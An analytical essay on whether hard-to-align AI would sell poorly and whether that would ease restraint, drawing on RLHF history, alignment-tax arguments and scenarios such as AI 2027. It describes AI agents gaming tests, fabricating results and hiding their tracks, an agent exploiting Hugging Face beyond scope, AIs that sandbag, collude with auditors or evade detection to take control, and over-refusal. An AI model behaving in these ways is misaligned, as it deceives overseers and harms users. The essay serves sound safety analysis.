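# Would hard-to-align AI sell badly, and would that make it easier to restrain?

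## The question and the steps of the argument

AI alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its developer or user intends. Developers pursue it mostly through training, in which they adjust a model until its behaviour fits written principles or human judgements of its answers. Nobody knows how well such methods will work on more powerful systems. A hard-alignment world is a possible future in which it proves very difficult to make powerful AI systems reliably do what people intend.

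Restraint means any binding or voluntary limit on building or deploying AI, from conditions on a release to an outright ban. Some companies have promised voluntary limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists an OpenAI framework under which the company would stop developing a model in its "Critical" risk tier until safeguards met the required standard.

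If alignment is hard, will AI products be so unreliable that fewer people buy them? If so, would a poorer industry find it harder to fight off limits on AI?

### Alignment, seen and unseen

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment more broadly, as a system's tendency to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, without specifying whose. A narrower definition suits a question about sales. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) points out that people use "misalignment" both for a departure from a target that someone fixed in advance and for almost any behaviour that ends in harm. The looser usage makes every harmful product misaligned after the fact, so the claim that misalignment hurts sales becomes nearly true by definition. Under the narrower usage, an aligned system can still do harm by accident, and a misaligned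 one may do none.

The phrase "developer or user" also hides a possible conflict between the two. A developer may want long conversations when the user wants a short answer, and the user has a reason to stop paying only if the AI departs from the user's own wishes.

Misalignment can put buyers off only if somebody sees it. A visible failure is misaligned behaviour that a customer or developer notices in ordinary use or testing. Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) gives examples from earlier models: Claude Sonnet 3.7 often gamed the tests meant to check its code, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot.

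Buyers and developers judge a system by its results, which do not reveal hidden misalignment. The essay *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024) illustrates this with an invented factory scheduler called Planner. Planner produces excellent schedules and earns its owners' trust, while using a little of its processing power to study the factory's network for a way to take over more computers. Another invented system, Helper, is harder to classify. When asked whether an economic policy will raise the budget deficit, Helper gives the answer that suits its overseer's bias, because nobody can check it at the time. The lie comes out once the policy takes effect, but the customer has presumably paid long before then.

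### What "hard" can mean

People who call alignment hard may mean different things. Some mean that getting current models to behave is difficult and expensive. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published a review of the most capable internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the review documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and in some of them the agents fabricated results or tried to cover their tracks. However, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, rates most current language models as pretty well aligned. Many of the most alarming examples also come from experiments that researchers staged to provoke bad behaviour,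 as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes, so customers may never encounter anything like them.

Others mean that the difficulty will come later, with systems more capable than people. Leopold Aschenbrenner gives the usual reason in *Want to win the AGI race?* (2023). Current methods rely on human supervision, but people cannot supervise work they cannot follow, such as 100,000 lines of code too complicated to read. They would therefore miss bad behaviour in that work and be unable to train it away.

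It may also be impossible to verify that an AI is aligned. Großmann collects formal results on this. Deciding whether a simple feed-forward neural network satisfies a non-trivial alignment property on every possible input is NP-hard, which in practice means that the check can become infeasible as the network grows. For architectures that can run any computer program, no general procedure can decide whether such a property holds, and no finite set of observations can certify good behaviour across an open-ended range of situations. These are worst-case results, so a restricted system or a narrow property may still be easy to check.

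Different kinds of alignment difficulty would have very different commercial effects. If aligning present models is expensive, that affects products now on sale. If alignment becomes difficult only at superhuman ability, today's products and revenue are unaffected. If the only problem is verification, a product might work perfectly well, but its maker would be unable to prove it to a cautious hospital or a regulator.

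Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) places the possible levels of difficulty on one scale, according to which technique would be sufficient to align AI powerful enough to transform society. Its follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, also describes what failures would look like in each range of the scale.

| Levels | What would be enough | How failures would appear |
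|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Good behaviour by default, training on human feedback, or feedback from an AI that applies written principles | In the open; developers can patch them, much as they debug software |
| 4–7 | Oversight better than unaided humans can give, tools that read a model's internal workings, and at level 7 experiments on dangerous but containable systems | More and more concealed; the system behaves well wherever overseers would catch it |
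| 8–10 | New theory, a replacement for today's deep learning, or (at level 10) nothing | Suddenly, with perhaps one chance to get it right |

The scale is ordinal, so level 8 is harder than level 4 but not necessarily twice as hard. Martin placed the methods used in 2023 between levels 2 and 3. A year later, the follow-up reported no known failures at level 4 or above, except in experiments designed to produce them. METR's cases of agents covering their tracks suggest that this has changed, although those agents did not hide their actions well enough to avoid being caught.

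Martin also argues that a technique too weak for the true difficulty of alignment will still make a system appear aligned for a while, and that many such techniques make the system more useful and so easier to sell.

### Misalignment and lack of ability

An AI product can be unreliable because it is misaligned or because it is not capable enough, and the customer sees a wrong answer either way. More capable models should fix the second problem, but misalignment would remain if alignment is hard. Weak sales of a product that is not capable enough are therefore little evidence of how misalignment affects sales.

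*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's programming model Codex, gives a workable definition of misalignment. A model is misaligned if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, even though it can produce A and can tell when users want A and when they want B. A model counts as capable of something if, for instance, a better prompt or a small amount of extra training brings the ability out. Codex met this definition. When its prompt contained subtle bugs, it tended to write worse code than it could. Instructing it to write correct code helped only a little, and the gap between the code it wrote and the code it could write grew with the size of the model.

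In a more dramatic case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in 2026. Großmann quotes one agent's note that the exploit was "outside intended scope". The agent carried on because the task was otherwise impossible and its peers were doing the same. Its note shows that it could tell what its users wanted, so lack of ability doesn't explain what it did.

Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, measured the two properties separately. They took 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer, removed a necessary piece of information from each set of instructions, and hid it in a file or message that the agent would come across while working. Next to it they planted an irrelevant request, such as creating an extra file. Their alignment score multiplies two rates:

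T = U × R

U is how often the agent finishes the task after seeing the needed information, counting only tasks it can do with full instructions. R is how often it ignores the irrelevant request. GPT-5.5 was the most able of the ten models tested, completing 73% of the original tasks, but it scored 23% for alignment, with U at 85% and R at 27%. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 70% and scored 72% for alignment. Qwen-3.6-35B, the least able model, completed 31% but scored 37% for alignment, higher than GPT-5.5.

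The planted requests never interfered with the main job. GPT-5.5 typically did what the user asked and then did something nobody had asked for. A customer who checked only whether the work got done would have ranked it first.

Ability and alignment are not independent, though. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), differences in ability accounted for 43% of the variation in alignment between models on professional tasks and 50% on command-line tasks. A component unrelated to ability accounted for another 39% on each, with somewhat weaker statistical evidence for the professional tasks. So when buyers complain that a model is unreliable, their complaint is usually partly about ability, and sales figures alone cannot show how much.

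### Why the difficulty of alignment matters for policy

People's beliefs about how hard alignment is tend to determine what they want done about AI. *Senses of Alignment By Default*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, sorts opinion into five positions. The most optimistic is that intelligence brings good behaviour with it, so rules about alignment are a waste of effort. The second is that ordinary commercial incentives will keep dangerously misaligned systems off the market. The third calls for normal caution and moderate regulation, and the fourth holds that alignment is achievable but needs a special effort. The most pessimistic is that only a radical curb on AI development avoids catastrophe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group long known for its pessimism about alignment, holds this last view. Großmann quotes its 2026 call to stop AI development altogether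 until someone has solved the alignment problem. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* says that if alignment is very hard, people must shut development down or probably die, and if it is less hard, they should mainly work on alignment.

The same post then dismisses a shutdown as not really an option. *Senses of Alignment By Default* is nearly as pessimistic about a halt, because it would be hard to coordinate and enforce. It suggests judging any effort by multiplying the probability of a given world, the value of acting in that world, and the chance that the action succeeds there. The commercial argument bears on the last factor, since it implies that restraint is easier to achieve in the world where it is needed.

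An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 30% chance that alignment is hard and a 10% chance of strict limits on AI. If the two are unrelated, there is a 3% chance that limits are both needed and in place. Now suppose the chance of limits is 20% if alignment is hard and 6% if it isn't. The overall chance of limits is still about 10%, but the chance that they are both needed and in place doubles to 6%. If hard alignment somehow went with a richer industry instead, and the chance of limits in that case fell to 5%, the chance of both would drop to 1.5%.

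### Four steps, and what would break them

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Difficulty in aligning AI produces visible failures.
2. Visible failures reduce sales and adoption.
3. Lower sales reduce the industry's political strength.
4. A weaker industry makes restraint more likely.

Some people accept every step of the argument. Others expect misaligned systems to sell very well. A third group considers partly aligned systems the worst case, because they become good enough to sell before they are trustworthy.

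Step 1 requires failures that are both noticeable and hard to fix. Misalignment that nobody notices will not reduce sales, and a bug that developers can patch in a week will not reduce them for long. On Martin's scale, failures tend to have only one of these properties, since those at the easy levels are visible but fixable and those at harder levels are lasting but hidden. The step also fails if alignment becomes hard only with later systems, and it could be true for some years and then stop being true. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators of that attack calls it a major warning shot and adds that it might be the last.

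Buyers who notice a failure may still keep buying. They might prefer a very capable model that sometimes lies to a less capable honest one, or find that checking its work costs less than doing the work themselves. Whether they stop buying depends largely on who gets hurt. *Senses of Alignment By Default* finds market pressure plausible where harms are easy to see, and less so as they become catastrophic, diffuse or delayed. If every competing product has the same fault, customers must accept it or go without.

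Poor sales would not weaken AI developers politically if their political strength came from other sources. Investors who expect future profits can fund lobbying, and a company can also fund it from another profitable business. A government may protect AI developers for the sake of jobs, investment or military advantage, even if they sell few subscriptions. An industry might even lobby harder when it is threatened.

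Efforts to restrain AI could still fail even if AI companies had little political influence. Restraint needs people who want it, and a product that few people use and many laugh at may not frighten anyone into passing a law. Rivalry between countries can also block limits. And a developer with disappointing sales but patient backers can go on training more dangerous systems without releasing them, so slow adoption does not by itself delay their development.

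Visible failures could also lead to restraint without affecting sales. Aschenbrenner expects the public, the press and governments to react to powerful AI as they did to covid in early 2020, late and clumsily but with great force, and to refuse to let anyone deploy a system that many experts think might destroy humanity. If he is right, a developer that couldn't align its system couldn't deploy it, even if customers wanted it. A political backlash after an AI failure would therefore be poor evidence for steps 2 and 3, because it could happen even if the industry were richer than ever.

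## The case that unaligned systems sell badly and so are easier to restrain

### Ability that users could not reach

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that continued whatever text a user typed. It could translate or answer questions, but only if the user wrote the text so that a translation or an answer was the most likely continuation. Users shared tricks for doing this, such as starting with a few worked examples. That year John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued that needing such tricks was an alignment problem. GPT-3 might be able to do a task and still not do it, because it had learned to predict what a person would write next, which is often different from what the user needs.

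Wentworth accepted that lack of ability would remain the main limit on GPT-3's usefulness for a while. But developers knew how to increase ability by building larger models and training them on more text. They had no comparable method for directing that ability to the user's task, so Wentworth expected alignment to become the main limit soon. The problem would get worse once models surpassed people in some field, since it is unclear how to get better-than-human work from a system that learned by imitating human writing.

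If that is right, hard alignment limits what an AI company can sell, and bigger models don't raise that limit much. In the 2021 experiments on Codex, larger models fell further short of their own ability, which fits this prediction.

One reader objected that "the alignment problem" was coming to mean any difference between the system people have and the one they want. Wentworth responded by excluding from the term every failure that a better predictor would fix. The same reader suspected that OpenAI could solve the problem with a few months of work on GPT-3's interface, in which case the ceiling would not last long.

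### How human feedback improved the product

OpenAI found a fix through alignment research. Paul Christiano, who led early work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), wanted to get a basic method working so that researchers could move on to harder alignment problems. OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT.

First, people write good answers to sample instructions, and the developer trains the language model to imitate them. InstructGPT needed roughly 13,000 of these demonstrations, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers. Next, people rank several of the model's answers to the same request. A second model, called a reward model, learns from these rankings to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model until its answers score well with the reward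 model.

Ouyang and colleagues (2022) tested whether this helped in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by having people compare answers to the kind of requests OpenAI's customers sent. The judges preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, the judges chose InstructGPT 85% of the time (±3 points). GPT-3 did better with worked examples in its prompt, but the judges still chose InstructGPT in 71% of those comparisons (±4 points).

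The two models had the same architecture and differed only in the extra training on human data, so most of the gap probably came from ability that GPT-3 already had but did not use. Clever prompting recovered some of that ability and RLHF recovered more, much as Wentworth's argument would suggest. After only their first round of training, models still complete text instead of following instructions, as *From Tokens To Agents* explains, so every company that sells an assistant has to give it similar extra training.

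### Alignment taxes, positive and negative

Alignment researchers had mostly expected aligned systems to be at a disadvantage. They call the disadvantage an alignment tax, meaning the extra cost or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. Jan Leike, who took over Christiano's team at OpenAI in 2021, divides it into three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

- A performance tax is a loss of ability at some task.
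- A development tax is the expense of aligning the model, such as researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who give feedback.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the wait between having a pretrained model and having one that is aligned enough to release.

Leike suggests measuring the performance tax in computing power. Suppose alignment training lowers a model's performance at some task. The tax is the extra computing power the aligned model then needs, while in use, to get back to the old level:

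T = (C_aligned − C_unaligned) / C_unaligned

If the aligned model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, its costs double and the tax is 100%. If it must produce four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%. (Leike's essay gives 40% for this case because it counts the first answer as an extra cost.) A negative T means the unaligned model needs extra computing power to keep up.

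The size of the tax matters because customers can leave. Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax could be prohibitive when several companies have equally capable pretrained models, particularly if the customers are developers who can easily switch models.

InstructGPT's performance tax depended on what people measured. The first version did worse on some standard tests of question answering and translation, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the later training. The tax was heavily negative on usability. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to unaligned models of similar size, and Leike thinks they would have preferred it even if OpenAI had used far more computing power to run the unaligned ones.

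A 2024 essay, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, treats results like these as a reason for broader hope. It argues that the best outcome would be an alignment technique that improves performance so much that nobody could compete without it. RLHF already comes close, since all the leading companies use it, including some that show little concern about catastrophe. The essay also quotes a 2022 paper in which Anthropic reported that alignment training improved the abilities of its large models but reduced those of models below about 10 billion parameters. If that trend continues, developers who skip alignment will give up more performance as models grow.

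Image generators are a counterexample. OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 with safety restrictions that blocked some legitimate uses, while Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and more people adopted them. Leike warns that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways.

Readers of *The case for a negative alignment tax* raised a related objection. RLHF usually trains a model both to help the user and to refuse harmful requests. One reader doubted that a company would lose any capability by dropping the refusal training, and thought it might gain some. Users do often complain about refusals. So the negative tax seems to come from making the model do what its user wants, and a company can get that benefit without the restrictions that protect everyone else.

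Another reader pointed out that alignment work could make AI more useful on average even if a safe version of a society-changing AI remained much harder to build than a dangerous one. This is a serious problem for the prediction that misaligned AI will sell badly, which requires a negative alignment tax for whichever kind of alignment turns out to be hard. RLHF is evidence about a kind that turned out to be fairly easy. Leike guesses that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. The alignment process took about nine months the first time and about three once OpenAI could reuse its data and code, not far from the few months that a reader told Wentworth might be enough.

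### Does alignment work speed AI up?

Michael Nielsen, a researcher who takes the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, argues in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) that practical alignment work has brought that risk closer. Had ChatGPT behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users easily got to say terrible things, he thinks AI would still be a minor news story. Alignment made it attractive to customers, to companies that wanted to build on it, to investors and to governments. He compares alignment to the mechanisms that control when a nuclear bomb explodes, since nobody would build bombs that went off at random.

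Nielsen went further in a 2025 talk, *ASI existential risk*, describing alignment work as safety that the market supplies because it helps companies sell their products. Companies have much less reason to pay for safety that nobody buys, such as keeping dangerous technologies from spreading. In his account, RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for users, officials and journalists to welcome it, and its success helped start a heavily funded race towards superintelligence.

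Conversely, without practical alignment, customers and investors would have held back, and the race would have started later or run more slowly. Nielsen doesn't recommend leaving AI unaligned to delay or slow the race. In his earlier essay, he says he is torn, partly because people learn most about safety by working on real systems.

His comparison to a bomb that explodes at random and kills its owner is too strong for most AI products. A rude chatbot only embarrasses its maker. How much misalignment deters buyers depends on how badly it hurts them and what they want from the system. Nielsen expects armies and intelligence agencies to develop versions with far fewer social restrictions. They would accept an impolite model, but presumably not one that ignored orders.

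Christiano had defended RLHF against this charge in an essay earlier in 2023. He wrote that RLHF was not very important to revenue at that point, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and companies had other crude fixes for the obvious problems. He also argued that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. His wild guess was that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days nearer.

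He also thought that such slow progress could backfire. If models stay awkward to use, people underestimate what they can do, so investment stays low for longer. When people discover their mistake, they catch up abruptly, which leaves less time to study systems that are close to being dangerous. He would rather have the first society-changing AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a company that is already spending heavily can't suddenly multiply its spending.

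A critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of research investment by setting off a contest between Google and Microsoft. Christiano instead attributed ChatGPT's success to its conversational format, how easily anyone could try it, and public ignorance of how good language models had become. He noted that OpenAI already had one version of its model trained on demonstrations and another trained with RLHF, and that comparisons suggested only a modest difference between them. He thought training on good sample dialogues would have had much the same effect as RLHF.

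Christiano's argument defends RLHF well, but it does less to show that an unaligned model would have sold. Training a model on good dialogues also teaches it to do what its user wants, so by his own account ChatGPT needed some kind of alignment. People who hope that poor sales will slow AI should worry about how many ways there were to align ChatGPT. If one method had failed, a company could have switched to another and soon had a product to sell.

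### Safety as a condition of selling

Haydn Belfield (2023) uses the same link between alignment and revenue to argue, in *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe*, that firms should invest in safety out of self-interest, because a company earns nothing from a model it has to withdraw. Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific writing, three days after its release in 2022 because it confidently made up academic papers. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours. ChatGPT, by contrast, grew past 100 million users without OpenAI having to take it down or change it much.

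Belfield's other example is GPT-4. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and repeated adjustment, and reported that on its own tests the model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content and 40% more likely to give factual answers. Buyers have an obvious reason to want more factual answers. Refusing forbidden requests mostly protects OpenAI and other people, so it helps sales only through the company's reputation or by keeping the product online. The developers of Galactica and Tay also gave in to public embarrassment before customers had much chance to decide anything, so those cases are better evidence that bad behaviour can end a release than that it puts off buyers.

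In *Want to win the AGI race?*, Leopold Aschenbrenner addresses readers who mainly want to build powerful AI first, or before China does. He argues that alignment is worth a great deal of money even to them, because without it the backlash he predicts could keep their system off the market. A company could hardly deploy a future model throughout the economy if it couldn't be sure that the model would obey the law. A solution would be extremely valuable even if alignment turned out to be a major barrier in only half of all plausible futures. He adds that the solution would have to be clear enough for experts to agree that it worked.

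He expects company boards and staff to join that backlash, but all these groups would need to be able to recognise a misaligned system. Several readers replied that companies would mainly face pressure to make their systems look aligned.

### Two camps with the same premise

People with opposite politics can agree that misalignment loses money, and some of them conclude that the market will fix it. Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Meta, put this bluntly in a debate on extinction reported in *Can Humanity Survive AI*: "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." A more careful version of the argument is that a deceptive or disobedient model will be unreliable in many ordinary jobs, so companies will have to fix the fault to sell it. This applies particularly to agents, which carry out tasks on their own. An office that hands its work to an agent cares less than a chatbot user about whether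 the system is entertaining, and more about whether it leaks personal data or fakes test results.

The other camp hopes that companies will fail to fix the problem. One commenter's optimistic scenario starts with recent models' habit of gaming the measures that developers train them on. As training intensifies, models produce papers that look good to human readers and programs that pass their tests, but neither works. Each patch gives the models something new to game. AI stops improving until researchers solve the underlying problem, which may take a long time.

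Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that lack of trust is the main barrier to wider use of AI (testimony on openparliament.ca). He said people feel unable to rely on the systems and don't understand how they work, and he blamed the attempt to build one system that can replace a person at everything. He expects a large economic benefit from narrow-purpose tools that have passed reliability tests. On this view, restraining general-purpose systems need not shrink the AI industry.

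Together, the two camps' expectations suggest that few dangerous AI systems will be in use, provided that the faults that put buyers off are the same ones that make AI dangerous. If alignment is solvable, customers will pay companies to solve it, and if it isn't, the products will stay bad and the industry will stay small. But if the faults are different, companies can fix the ones that put buyers off, sell the product and leave the dangerous ones in place.

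### From poor sales to restraint

The last two of the four steps are political. Nobody seems to have published the complete argument, so anyone examining it has to assemble it from parts.

Nielsen asks whether society could switch off Facebook or X if they turned out to do more harm than good. He thinks it would be very difficult, because they have become part of everyday life and powerful interests have grown up around them. He expects the same of superintelligent systems. By the same reasoning, a product that few people depend on has few people to defend it. An industry has structural power when governments depend on its jobs, investment or technology, even if it spends nothing on lobbying. AI companies whose products never became essential would have less of this power.

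Christiano describes another part of this case while rejecting it. Trying to delay AI by avoiding work that makes it do what people want reminds him of lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public keeps opposing new ones. This might suit someone who only wanted lower taxes, but in the meantime everyone would bear the cost of a bad tax system. His comparison assumes that the tactic could succeed politically, because people are more willing to restrict something they find unpleasant.

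Some critics of safety research inside AI companies say that it mostly makes the companies' work seem safer, and that fewer people try to restrict a company whose work seems safe. If they are right, systems that misbehaved openly would attract more opposition. Like the backlash that Aschenbrenner predicts, this opposition wouldn't depend on how well the systems sold.

If disappointing revenue also makes investors wary, companies have less to spend on politics, and officials see less reason to protect the technology for the sake of growth. Each part of the argument is plausible, but none of these writers has measured how much political strength an AI company loses when its sales fall.

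Timing may matter more than the eventual size of the industry. If Nielsen is right about Facebook and X, a technology is easiest to restrict before people depend on it. A few years of unreliable products could therefore give legislators a chance to act, even if companies later solved the problem. But Christiano's point about catching up also applies here, and if legislators let those years pass, they could face a sudden rush of capable systems with no rules ready.

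### The best reason to believe it, and its weakest assumption

The best reason to expect misalignment to hurt sales is that companies already pay to reduce it, even when they have little interest in preventing catastrophe, because a model that ignores instructions is a poor product. Customers will probably have more at stake as they give AI longer jobs, since they can read each chatbot answer and discard the bad ones but may not check a 100-step job until the end. If an agent had an independent 1% chance of departing from its instructions at each step, it would follow them all the way through only about 37% of such jobs.

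The weakest assumption is that customers will notice failures that developers cannot train away. Developers can usually notice the same failures customers do. They can then collect examples and train the model to behave differently, which is roughly how GPT-3 became InstructGPT. Developers can't do this when people are unable to follow the model's work, but customers can't judge such work either and may keep buying it.

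Some failures could still be both obvious and persistent. Christiano points to failures that do great damage but happen too rarely to show up often in training. If an agent wiped a company's records once in every 100,000 jobs, its developer would have very few examples to train on, and one such accident might scare off a bank or a hospital. Models that game whatever measure developers use would also qualify, provided that customers discovered the bad work soon enough to blame the model. Poor sales would restrain the industry only if failures like these were common enough to keep most buyers away and persisted through several years of well-funded attempts to fix them.

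## The case that misaligned systems can sell very well

Developers notice most of the failures that put customers off, and they have good reason to fix them. If they fix only the faults that people notice, the systems they sell will look reliable whether or not they are. Sales would then be very weak evidence of alignment, and the AI industry could grow rich even if alignment is hard.

### Fixing what people can see

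A developer can't reward a model for being aligned, because nobody can measure alignment directly. It rewards results that look good to a person, an automated test or another AI. Hidden faults can survive this process in four steps:

1. The developer trains a model on many tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.
2. Testers and early customers report faults, and the developer trains the model not to repeat them.
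3. Faults that nobody noticed stay in the model. If one of them raises the score, as hiding a failed test might, training strengthens it.
4. The developer releases the version with the best results, and customers choose between rival products in the same way.

This can happen even if everyone at the company is careful and honest. Suppose it has 100 candidate versions of a model, of which 40 are sound, 40 have a visible fault and 20 have a hidden one. Testers reject 38 of the versions with visible faults and none of those with hidden faults. Of the 62 versions left, 22 are faulty, compared with 60 at the start, so the testing was worth doing. But 20 of those 22 have faults that customers can't see.

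Training can also turn a visible fault into a hidden one. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagines how this might happen in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. Companies first sell customer-service AIs. Some of the AIs give false information about products, explain how to do dangerous things or insult people. Others refuse to answer reasonable questions because their developers punished such faults too heavily. The companies recreate the situations that cause these problems and train the AIs to behave better. Complaints fall, and some people conclude that the market takes care of safety.

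Later, the companies give AIs more ambitious jobs, such as finding a profitable trading strategy. Some AIs fake data to make a new algorithm look better than the old one, and others break into bank accounts. The companies respond as before, and the incidents again become rarer.

Punishing an AI for theft might teach it not to steal, but it might also teach it to steal only when nobody is likely to find out. Suppose an undetected theft earns a reward g, a detected one costs a penalty P, and q is the chance of detection. An AI that cared only about its average reward would steal whenever

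q < g / (g + P)

If the penalty is nine times the gain, theft is profitable when the chance of detection is below 10%. Raising the penalty to 99 times the gain lowers that threshold to 1%. The company sees fewer thefts, and those that remain are the least likely to be discovered. Karnofsky accepts that such caution would be useful if auditors could catch deception in enough real situations. He worries more about an AI that waits for a chance to take control permanently, after which nobody could punish it.

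Karnofsky imagines two people at a leading AI company arguing about a chart of these incidents. The first points out that more powerful models cause fewer of them and infers that a big enough model would cause none. The second replies that the AIs may be getting better at avoiding detection, which would also fit the chart. Karnofsky compares this to the case of the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while testers were catching his rivals. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times, and it was years after his last win that investigators concluded he had doped throughout his career.

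### What customers pay for

A reader, Akash, raised a similar objection to *Want to win the AGI race?*, Aschenbrenner's argument that alignment is worth a great deal of money. Akash agreed that companies have a commercial interest in safety, but thought customers would mostly reward a system for appearing to do what they want. Companies would therefore spend heavily to avoid embarrassments like Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose strange behaviour reached the front page of the New York Times in 2023, but would have much less reason to study models that recognise when they are being tested or only pretend to be aligned. A company that solved only the problems that hurt sales would probably fool itself into thinking its systems were safe.

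Another reader defended Aschenbrenner, pointing out that he was counting on customers but also on governments, the press and perhaps industry standards, which might demand tests that are harder to fool than an ordinary buyer.

One crux is whether outside evaluators can find problems that customers can't. If so, they may block a product that would have sold well, but otherwise their approval will help the company sell it.

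### A boom that people judge by its results

Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) imagines an economy in which every visible problem gets fixed. AI systems run factories, warehouses and construction sites, design robots and choose investments. Investors can't tell whether the boom is a bubble, but they can see huge solar farms going up and don't want to miss out. The American defence establishment wants the economy to grow at least as fast as China's, because a country that fell even a few years behind might no longer matter.

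In the story, people soon can't tell why one factory design is better than another. Christiano gives some reasons in a talk on the same subject, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. AI systems will have seen far more data about their field than any person has, and they think much faster. People may also hand over to AI the job of learning a field well enough to use AI in it. People in the story judge by results instead. Shareholders get their money, consumers like the products, and American cities survive elaborate war games.

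Some things go wrong along the way. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. An AI-run factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent results that aren't backed by any revenue. In a war game, drones make sure that reports from a city will still look fine, then let the enemy take the city.

The owners fix all of this by penalising an adviser heavily if its profits turn out to be fraudulent, using the corrected figures when someone revises an audit, and checking on the city by satellite. The AIs learn to avoid anything that might look suspicious today or next year. Everyone knows that a carelessly trained system will betray its owner immediately, so nobody uses one any more. This is the market pressure that Belfield described, and it produces much better products.

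In this scenario, many people are frightened, and for a long time they could still shut the system down. But a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its own AI forecasts show how much it would lose. Meanwhile, people are getting beautiful new homes and can't point to any clear harm. When drones begin to kidnap and extort people, governments stop them with new rules and more surveillance. However, governments strongly prefer rules that don't make their economies less competitive, and eventually nobody understands how the rules work.

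The AIs in this story try to make sure that nobody ever reports a problem. They have no secret ambitions, and for years the easiest way to avoid reports is to prevent problems. Eventually they find that they can take over the cameras and other sensors and stop anyone who would interfere.

Christiano didn't consider this the most likely future. He expected alignment to be easier than in the story, society to be less competent and the outcome to be better. He put the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each. He also thought the story would be much less frightening if the changes took decades, because people would have time to solve problems as they arose.

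### Selling one model and hiding another

AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, gives more detail about the business. An imaginary company called OpenBrain leads the American industry. (The authors later added that 2027 was their single most likely year for AI to match people at most work, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.)

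The first agents sell despite obvious faults. In 2025 they bungle simple jobs, and the best cost hundreds of dollars a month, yet many companies find uses for them. OpenBrain's revenue reaches $35 billion in 2026, but it spends $40 billion on computing that year, so it still needs investors who expect much more revenue. In July 2027 it releases Agent-3-mini, which is better than a typical OpenBrain employee and ten times cheaper than the full Agent-3. New businesses form around it, and investors invest billions.

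The full Agent-3 is honest only about things its trainers can check. Early in training, it sometimes invents data. It does this less often as training continues, but the company can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

OpenBrain is unpopular despite its strong sales, with 25% of Americans approving of it and 60% disapproving. Its American rivals, which can no longer compete, ask for immediate regulation to slow it down, but by then the president supports OpenBrain. The rivals' request suggests that weak sales could sometimes lead part of the industry to favour restraint, though here the companies that change sides are losing influence.

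By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which it uses for its own research and doesn't sell. Agent-4 is secretly working against the company. OpenBrain tests it with the older Agent-3, which finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment research, as if Agent-4 had been putting part of its ability into doing that work badly. Detectors inside the model also suggest it often thinks about deception and takeover. But the detectors sometimes raise false alarms, and each finding could have an innocent explanation.

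When OpenBrain's alignment researchers learn of this, they circulate a memo, and someone leaks it. The public is furious, Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. With a Chinese company two months behind, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem.

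Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 develops extremely profitable products, lobbies the government and becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. OpenBrain releases it to the public in 2028, after a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) shows that Agent-5 would refuse malicious requests. The economy booms. People mock safety researchers because the disasters they predicted haven't happened. In 2030, the AI that replaced Agent-5 kills almost everyone.

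Customers who buy Agent-3-mini never use Agent-4, so they couldn't have discovered its misalignment. Only people inside the company see the evidence at first, and sales don't fall even after the leak. Public anger leads to more government oversight, but the overseers have the same reason to continue as the company. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up scenario, makes the race even closer, with two American rivals only a month behind OpenBrain. A company that paused alone would lose its lead within weeks.

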